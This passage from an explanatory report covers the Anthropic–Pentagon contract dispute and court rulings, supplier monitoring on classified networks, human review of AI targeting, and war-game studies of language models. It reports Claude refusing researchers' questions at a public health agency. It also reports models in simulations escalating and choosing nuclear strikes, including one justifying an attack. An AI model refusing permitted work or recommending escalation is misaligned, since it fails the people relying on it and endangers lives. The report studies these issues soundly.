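Lin found that Section 3252 deals with covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. The department had also broken its own rules, which required its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided the assessment instead. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier but ruled the further punishment illegal.

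The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), without rejecting her reading of Section 3252. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the 2018 act is broader than Section 3252 and does not require hostile intent. It also found that the department designated Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The department had skipped steps that the act requires before an exclusion, but the majority considered this harmless.

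Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the evidence the majority accepted. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act also requires malicious intent.

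Some of this evidence looks weaker in the California record. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case Michael described, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Michael identified no attempt to stop that use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit could still uphold the designation because it asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour.

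On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

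The designation under the 2018 act remains in force, despite Anthropic's victory in California, until a court or the department changes it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could use the same reasoning against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. Anthropic estimated that the designation and the wider ban on business could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Other suppliers now have to consider that risk before asking for their own limits.

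### Has the Pentagon removed Claude?

The Pentagon has probably removed Claude from its classified war work, but no published document confirms this. The original 180-day period ended at the start of September. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the migration was nearly due to finish. Mondaq gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all work with Anthropic.

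In November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he replied, and not for supply chain activities or anything that Anthropic refuses to do. His answer supports the view that Maven no longer uses Claude, but he did not rule out all use by the Pentagon.

Other Anthropic products may still be in use. Lin cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, was starting to use Mythos, a model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defence. In May Michael called Mythos a separate matter. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that a newer version had become available to approved US public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud, but did not mention any Pentagon users.

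Contractors may also keep using Claude for some purposes. Government lawyers told the California court that the Section 3252 designation did not stop a contractor from using Claude as a general tool to write software, even for a military system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Under the 2018 act, contractors need to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. Code that Claude wrote could therefore stay in military systems long after contractors remove the model.

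### What a supplier can see and enforce

Anthropic protects its commercial models by training Claude to behave as intended, monitoring use for signs of harm, and making customers accept a usage policy. On a classified network, the monitoring and the policy lose most of their effectiveness.

Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the department's prompts, and the monitoring software cannot block anything. After delivery, the company cannot change the model or shut it down. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

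Michael's fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation therefore had no technical basis, and the government dropped it. The D.C. Circuit relied instead on Anthropic's control over the model's training and its ability to supply new versions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But Anthropic cannot introduce a new version unnoticed, because the department and its cloud providers test each model before they approve it for operations. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

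Training is the only protection that stays with the model on a closed network, where a model that has learned to refuse a request may still refuse it. But the model has only the text, files and images it receives. If an officer asks for a ranked list of vehicles, Claude cannot tell whether she will check each one or another program will pass the list straight to a drone. It is therefore hard to train a model to follow a limit that depends on whether a person approves an attack.

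If Anthropic learned of a breach, it could sue, let the contract lapse or withhold its next model. But it would probably have to learn of the breach from a partner, a customer or a leak, as Microsoft learned from journalists how an Israeli unit was using its cloud. A contract could help by giving the supplier's security-cleared staff the right to inspect records of use, starting with the risk scores that Claude Gov already produces.

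### Do the other companies' terms add anything?

OpenAI's published limits sound similar to Anthropic's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI announced in July that its Pentagon contracts bar use "to direct autonomous weapons systems", for mass domestic surveillance or for "high-stakes automated decisions". Taken literally, these limits go beyond US policy. But "direct" could be read narrowly. A model that labels a vehicle for a drone's steering software might not count as directing the drone.

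It is unclear why the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it refused from Anthropic. OpenAI's summary may describe broader limits than its contract contains. If the contract banned autonomous uses only where law or department policy already required a human, the ban would be compatible with "any lawful use" and add no restriction to existing rules. Amodei, who runs a competing company, suspected something similar. In an internal memo that leaked in March, he dismissed the safeguards that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department as "safety theater". Lin's ruling suggests another explanation, that the Pentagon was reacting more to Anthropic's public criticism than to its terms.

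Google's ban on using its models in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight is as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The ban could still matter if a defense secretary cancelled the directive, but only if it is in Google's Pentagon contract, not just its general rules.

xAI agreed terms with the department in February, a month after Hegseth's order on contract language, so its contract presumably allows any lawful use. AP has also reported that one company's contract requires human oversight of autonomous missions, but did not name the company.

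| Supplier | Limit on autonomous use | Does it add to existing law and policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | Yes, since policy allows autonomous weapons that senior officials approve |
| OpenAI | No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | Yes, if the contract is as broad as the summary |
| Google | No autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Little, since the directive has a similar standard |
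| xAI | Presumably none beyond the law | No |
| Company that AP did not name | Human oversight of autonomous missions | Yes, if "oversight" means that a person can watch and stop the mission |

None of these limits clearly requires an officer to spend a minimum amount of time on each target or to check the intelligence behind it. A person who approves a list of 50 buildings in an hour would probably satisfy all of them.

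### Who should set the limit?

Supporters of the Pentagon's position argue that the government is more accountable, because voters can replace it if it misuses force but cannot replace a company's board. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, adds that if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a tool that forces depend on, commanders cannot be sure of having it when they need it.

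The best evidence for this worry comes from Michael, who said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A crew facing a missile attack would have no time to call. But the department would need to call only for an exception, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. If commanders know a limit in advance, they can plan to use a different tool for the tasks it rules out.

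The claim that Anthropic held a veto was stronger when it was the only supplier of frontier models on the most classified networks. Now that the department has agreements with eight companies, one supplier's refusal takes away one tool and leaves the decision with the government.

The judges also worried that Claude might behave unpredictably. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She may be right, but the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to test every model and keep a backup rather than to single out Anthropic.

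Anthropic bases its case partly on its understanding of how its models behave and fail. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from this understanding, and that it was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. A manufacturer that knows its brakes fail in snow should not have to sell them for use in the Arctic. The Vals AI tests support this caution, since a later Claude model repeatedly marked a school as a military target in them.

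The department can reply that it tests the models itself and knows far more than the supplier about the weapons and the enemy. It can also point out that unreliability should stop being a reason for limits as the models improve. Anthropic had a second reason, which better models would not remove. It told the court that giving up these limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A company may also decline business on those grounds, but they give it no special claim to be right about war.

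The argument from reliability also applies to a use that Anthropic allowed. If Claude confuses schools with barracks, it can do so on a list that an officer approves in seconds. Anthropic's limit relies on human approval to catch the model's mistakes, and whether it does depends on conditions that the company can neither see nor set.

Critics of both sides think Congress should set the rule. The public usually sees only summaries of these contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much a promise covers. The limits also change with each supplier. When the department replaces Claude with another model, Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare no longer applies, although the weapons and officers are the same. If the forces use an open-weight model, there may be no supplier to negotiate with.

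A statute would bind every supplier's customers equally, and courts could interpret it in public. The usual objection is that Congress moves too slowly, and the stalled Senate provisions on human judgment support this. Legislators may also settle for wording as vague as the directive's. OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast. Such a law would fit within the Pentagon's contract language, because a use that Congress had banned would no longer be lawful.

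## When should a commander rely on the machine, and when must a person intervene?

A commander can reasonably rely on a machine when waiting for a person to check its decision would do more harm than the check is likely to prevent. This is usually true when defending against an incoming missile, and rarely true when attacking a building that will still be there tomorrow. Most people in the debate agree on these two cases, but they disagree about the cases in between and about whether to leave those to commanders or set a fixed rule.

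### The main positions

Hegseth, who demanded "any lawful use" terms from suppliers, is the most powerful advocate of faster adoption. The best argument for his position is that delay also kills people. In a mass missile attack, a team that approves each interception by hand will let some missiles through. The argument is weaker for the rest of a campaign. Montgomery, the retired admiral, told CBS News that a country could fight a war without AI but that this would be "less desirable".

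Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, is more cautious. He told a special forces conference in Tampa, Florida, that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI to deliver lethal force, according to National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*. He can imagine AI helping to identify targets, but wants operators to be confident that force will land only where they intend. This condition does not settle how closely a person must be involved, because an operator could gain that confidence by approving each shot, or by testing a weapon thoroughly and limiting where it can fire. Toner, of Georgetown University, said commanders have a practical reason for such caution, since they want their missions to succeed, and friendly fire, civilian deaths and misidentified targets all count as failures.

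Others want a person to decide every lethal strike. Ukraine's rules reserve the final decision to attack for people, and CBS News reported that Anthropic's terms for government users required humans to make any decision about a military target. The best case for this position comes from close combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

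Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but that a machine should not have made the decision. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context and behaviour to infer which, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He limits this argument to ground combat and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

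His story supports the case for having someone who answers for the decision, because he immediately told his commander that the mistake was his responsibility. It does not show that people judge better than machines, since he had experienced soldiers and several sources of information and still chose wrongly. By his account, opponents such as Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, think more data and computing power will fix the machines' weaknesses. Researchers could test part of this disagreement by showing soldiers and models the same video clips from incidents in which investigators later established what the person on screen was doing.

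A third group would vary human control with the task. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight while choosing targets at machine speed. He wants them to redesign oversight instead of abandoning it, and wants allied governments to agree on which judgements people must make before these systems are fully integrated. He treats automated air defence as a special case because it works within narrow limits that a person sets in advance. This approach suits varied military work better than a single rule, but it lets people who are under pressure to strike quickly decide how much checking a strike needs.

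Supporters of prohibition do not want to rely on that judgement. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and Article 36 would stop armed forces from using software's output as the primary basis for a decision to kill. A ban's main advantage is that it still applies when a commander is tired, hurried or eager to produce results. Its main drawback is that it would also forbid attacks in which the machine would make fewer mistakes than a soldier.

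### Who sets the deadline?

Speed is a much stronger reason to rely on the machine when the enemy sets the deadline than when the commander's own side does. To tell the difference, a commander can ask what would happen if the strike took place an hour later. If a launcher would have fired by then, the enemy has set the deadline. If the aircraft would only miss their departure time, the commander's own side has set it and can usually change it. At Minab, the time pressure came from the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack, and the school building could not have moved during a delay.

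Surprise complicates this distinction. An attacker may need to hit many targets within minutes, before the enemy can disperse its forces. That is a sound military reason to attack at a fixed hour, but the attacker chooses the hour and can finish checking the targets beforehand. If the staff need two more days to check the list, the commander has to weigh the value of attacking now against the harm of striking unchecked targets.

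Advocates of faster adoption can reply that the enemy also sets the pace indirectly. If one side's headquarters plans an attack in minutes and the other's takes hours, the slower side may keep reacting to positions its enemy has already left. This is a good reason to collect evidence and draft plans faster, but a weaker reason to shorten the check on a fixed building, because the building will not move.

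Some decisions are urgent partly because of poor preparation. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had only about a minute to decide, but a working link to headquarters might have helped them. A commander can gain time by placing sensors further forward before an attack begins. A drone that keeps a mobile launcher in view also gives reviewers longer to check the target, because they are less likely to lose it while they wait.

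### When is a review worth the delay?

A simple rule shows how these considerations fit together. Let *e* be the chance that the machine is wrong about a target, *c* the share of its errors that a review would catch, *L* the harm of a wrong strike and *D* the expected harm of waiting for the review. Without a review, the expected harm is *e* × *L*. With a review, it is *e* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, plus *D*. The review therefore pays when:

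*e* × *c* × *L* > *D*

Suppose the machine is wrong about 2% of targets, a review would catch half of its errors, and a wrong strike does 100 units of harm. Then *e* = 0.02, *c* = 0.5 and *L* = 100, so the review prevents an average of one unit of harm per target. If the target is an incoming missile and waiting would do 30 units of harm, the commander should not wait. If it is a fixed building and waiting would do only 0.01 units, she should wait for the review. These numbers are invented, but the harm from waiting is so far from one unit in both cases that moderate changes to the numbers would not alter either answer.

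The result is closer for a mobile launcher that may drive away. If *D* is also 1, the review does as much harm as it prevents. The commander could make the review more worthwhile by keeping the launcher under watch, which lowers *D*, or by giving the reviewer a second source of evidence, which raises *c*.

A poor review may do no net good even when there is plenty of time. If a reviewer glances at each file and catches only one error in 200, *c* is 0.005 and reviewing the building prevents just 0.01 units of harm, as much as the delay causes.

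The right answer can also change during a war while the software stays the same. Suppose many friendly aircraft are flying near an air defence battery, and 60% of its missile alarms are false. A review that still catches half of the errors now prevents 30 units of harm per alarm. Waiting also does less harm, because only 40% of the alarms are real instead of 98%, so *D* falls from 30 to about 12. The crew should then check before firing, if they can do so in time. A commander who switches a battery to automatic fire during a missile attack therefore needs to decide in advance when to switch it back.

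### What the rule leaves out

**Legal duties** do not depend on this calculation. The duty to verify a target applies even if a staff officer estimates that the check would prevent less harm than the delay would cause. The calculation can help a commander decide where to send her reviewers first, but it cannot make an unlawful strike lawful.

Choosing *L* is also a moral judgement. If planners counted a foreign civilian's death as one unit of harm instead of 100, the review in the first example would save only 0.01 units and rarely seem worthwhile. The commander could be unaware of that choice if it were buried in a software setting.

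**Error rates are often unknown**, because armed forces publish little evidence about *e* or *c*. Suppose waiting would cause a loss of two units. With the other numbers unchanged, a review is worthwhile only if the machine is wrong more than 4% of the time. A commander who knows only that the error rate is between 1% and 10% cannot tell whether a review is worthwhile. The uncertainty gives her another reason to check, because each careful review provides evidence about how often the machine is wrong, and her force would need that evidence to justify skipping reviews.

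**Errors add up over many strikes.** At an error rate of 2%, the chance of at least one wrong strike passes 50% after 35 strikes, if the errors are independent. A list of 1,000 targets would contain about 20 mistakes. Different officers tend to make different mistakes, but a fault in shared software or a database can affect every headquarters that uses it.

Reviewers can use that repetition to find a fault. If 20 of the 1,000 targets have the same fault, a random sample of 150 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewers would still have to recognise the fault and then search the other 850 targets for it. For a planned campaign, checking a sample before the first strike is the minimum sensible precaution, but it does not replace the legal duty to verify each target.

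The rule also treats every correct identification as a good reason to strike. Summers explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out at all. In his example, a force could lawfully attack a senior enemy commander in a crowded area, but the strike might turn local people against the force or divide its allies. Language models could list such risks, but a person has to decide how much each one matters.

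### How the answer differs across five tasks

| Task | Who usually sets the deadline | Can people correct a mistake? | Where a person is most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Own side, except in battle | Usually | Checking large or unusual orders |
| Intelligence summaries | Either side | Yes, until someone acts on it | Checking sources before action |
| Missile defence | The enemy | Not after firing | Setting limits in advance and watching for false alarms |
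| Planned strikes on buildings | Own side | Not after impact | Verifying each target |
| Nuclear and crisis decisions | Either side | Often not | Making the decision with direct access to the evidence |

**Logistics** is the best place to rely on the machine. If software sends the wrong spare part to a base, staff can usually send the right one. Officials at Bradley's command mainly described AI as a way to reduce routine work. But a mistake about fuel or ammunition can kill soldiers in combat, so staff should check orders more closely when an error would do more harm.

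**Intelligence summaries** are useful for deciding what to read next, and nobody needs to check every sentence for that. A person should check a summary more carefully before anyone acts on it, as the near-boarding of the Chinese ship showed. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told lawmakers that forces in the Iran conflict used AI tools to lower the classification of secret intelligence so that drone operators could receive it sooner. A mistake in that work could expose a source, and nobody can make the information secret again. Removing too much could be just as dangerous if it cuts a warning the operator needs.

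**Missile defence** gives the strongest case for automatic action, but people still have a great deal to decide. Before an attack, they can choose the area the system covers, the speeds and flight paths of the objects it may fire at, and the conditions for automatic fire. They can also set different rules for ballistic missiles, which may leave no time to call headquarters, and for slower aircraft, which often leave enough time and may have a crew on board. A supervisor who can stop the system needs a display that shows why it has classified an object as a missile. Otherwise, she has no good basis for deciding whether to intervene.

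For **planned strikes on buildings**, the commander should normally wait for a person to verify the target. The reviewer should check who is using the building now and check again shortly before launch. If there are too few reviewers, the force can strike fewer targets. People arguing about speed often overlook this option because they assume the number of targets is fixed.

In **nuclear and crisis decisions**, *L* can be so large that even a very small error rate justifies a review. But a leader who believes missiles are about to destroy her country's weapons may also think waiting would be disastrous. Governments can reduce this pressure in peacetime by keeping some weapons on submarines that would survive a first strike, so they can confirm an attack before responding. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed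 states have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

AI can still affect the advice that leaders receive. CBS News reported that an internal Pentagon memo suggested forces were using Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons. CBS did not report what the AI did there, and the work may have had little to do with any decision to launch.

### Language models as leaders in war games

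Nobody can test a model in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have put models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early experiment in which eight copies of the same model each ran a country for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, ran ten simulations in each of three scenarios and did not tell the models that the events were simulated.

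All five models escalated early on, and none showed a statistically significant move towards peace during the simulations. The researchers could not reliably predict sudden jumps in escalation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack, and such attacks made up about 0.1% to 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The rate was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, which once explained an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." This version of GPT-4 lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

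These models are obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and others found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran fewer, longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

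At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. Each model controlled 14 sides in total, counting both sides of its game against itself:

| Model | Sides that used tactical nuclear weapons | Sides that threatened a strategic strike | Sides that reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
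| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both through simulated accidents |

The models never chose any of their eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender. Opponents de-escalated after a nuclear action in only 25% of the 268 cases where Payne could observe their next move.

GPT-5.2 appeared to become much more aggressive when games had a deadline. In games without one, 17% of the sides it played used tactical nuclear weapons, and it lost every game against other models. In games with a deadline, every side it played used them, and it won 75% of its games. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. But if a staff's own schedule can make a model's advice more aggressive, an unnecessary deadline is dangerous because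 it affects the model as well as the human reviewers.

### Why these games are not forecasts

In Payne's game, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The models may have escalated partly because the rules rewarded it. This weakens the comparison with real leaders, who could gain territory and still lose their cities. The result is still relevant, because a military staff would also give a model objectives and could describe them badly.

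Simulated accidents raised the totals too. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that these accidents always made an action more severe. They happened 46 times in the 21 games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser nuclear action. Payne disclosed this, but his totals still include the accidents. The post also notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear strikes or anything more severe in at most 11% of its actions. The 95% figure is much higher because it counts every game in which either side took at least one such action.

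News coverage added to the confusion. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or threats. Readers could easily confuse the figure for threats with the one for attacks.

Other games have produced calmer results. War on the Rocks described a game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. Its designers expected escalation after reading Rivera and Payne, but the players avoided war in two rounds in which they set their own aims, although the first round included nuclear demonstrations. Another War on the Rocks article argues that games between language models provide data about the models, not about how people behave in a crisis. Payne's 21 games therefore cannot show how likely a nuclear war is, even one in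 which leaders take advice from AI.

Jensen and colleagues came closer to testing advice. In August 2026 they published about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats, and the highest rate for nuclear use was 1.9%, from Gemini. Two of the five options were nuclear, so choosing at random would have given a rate of 40%. The questions had no correct answers, so the rates do not measure how often the models were wrong.

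The models' inconsistency matters more for a commander. When the researchers asked the same crisis question five times, with the options in a different order, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Answers also varied with the country being advised, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. A staff could ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning, though consistent answers could still all be wrong.

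Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that such problems are manageable and that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. Reducing the randomness of the model's output lowered its average escalation score by 48%. An instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation lowered the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. They tested only one model, with ten runs for each change, so the same instruction might do less in another model.

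This result is encouraging for a staff that wants cautious advice, but it also means that whoever writes the instructions can change the recommendation substantially, and could just as easily favour an attack. A commander who receives a model's advice in a crisis should therefore see the instructions and settings behind it, and any different answers the model gave.
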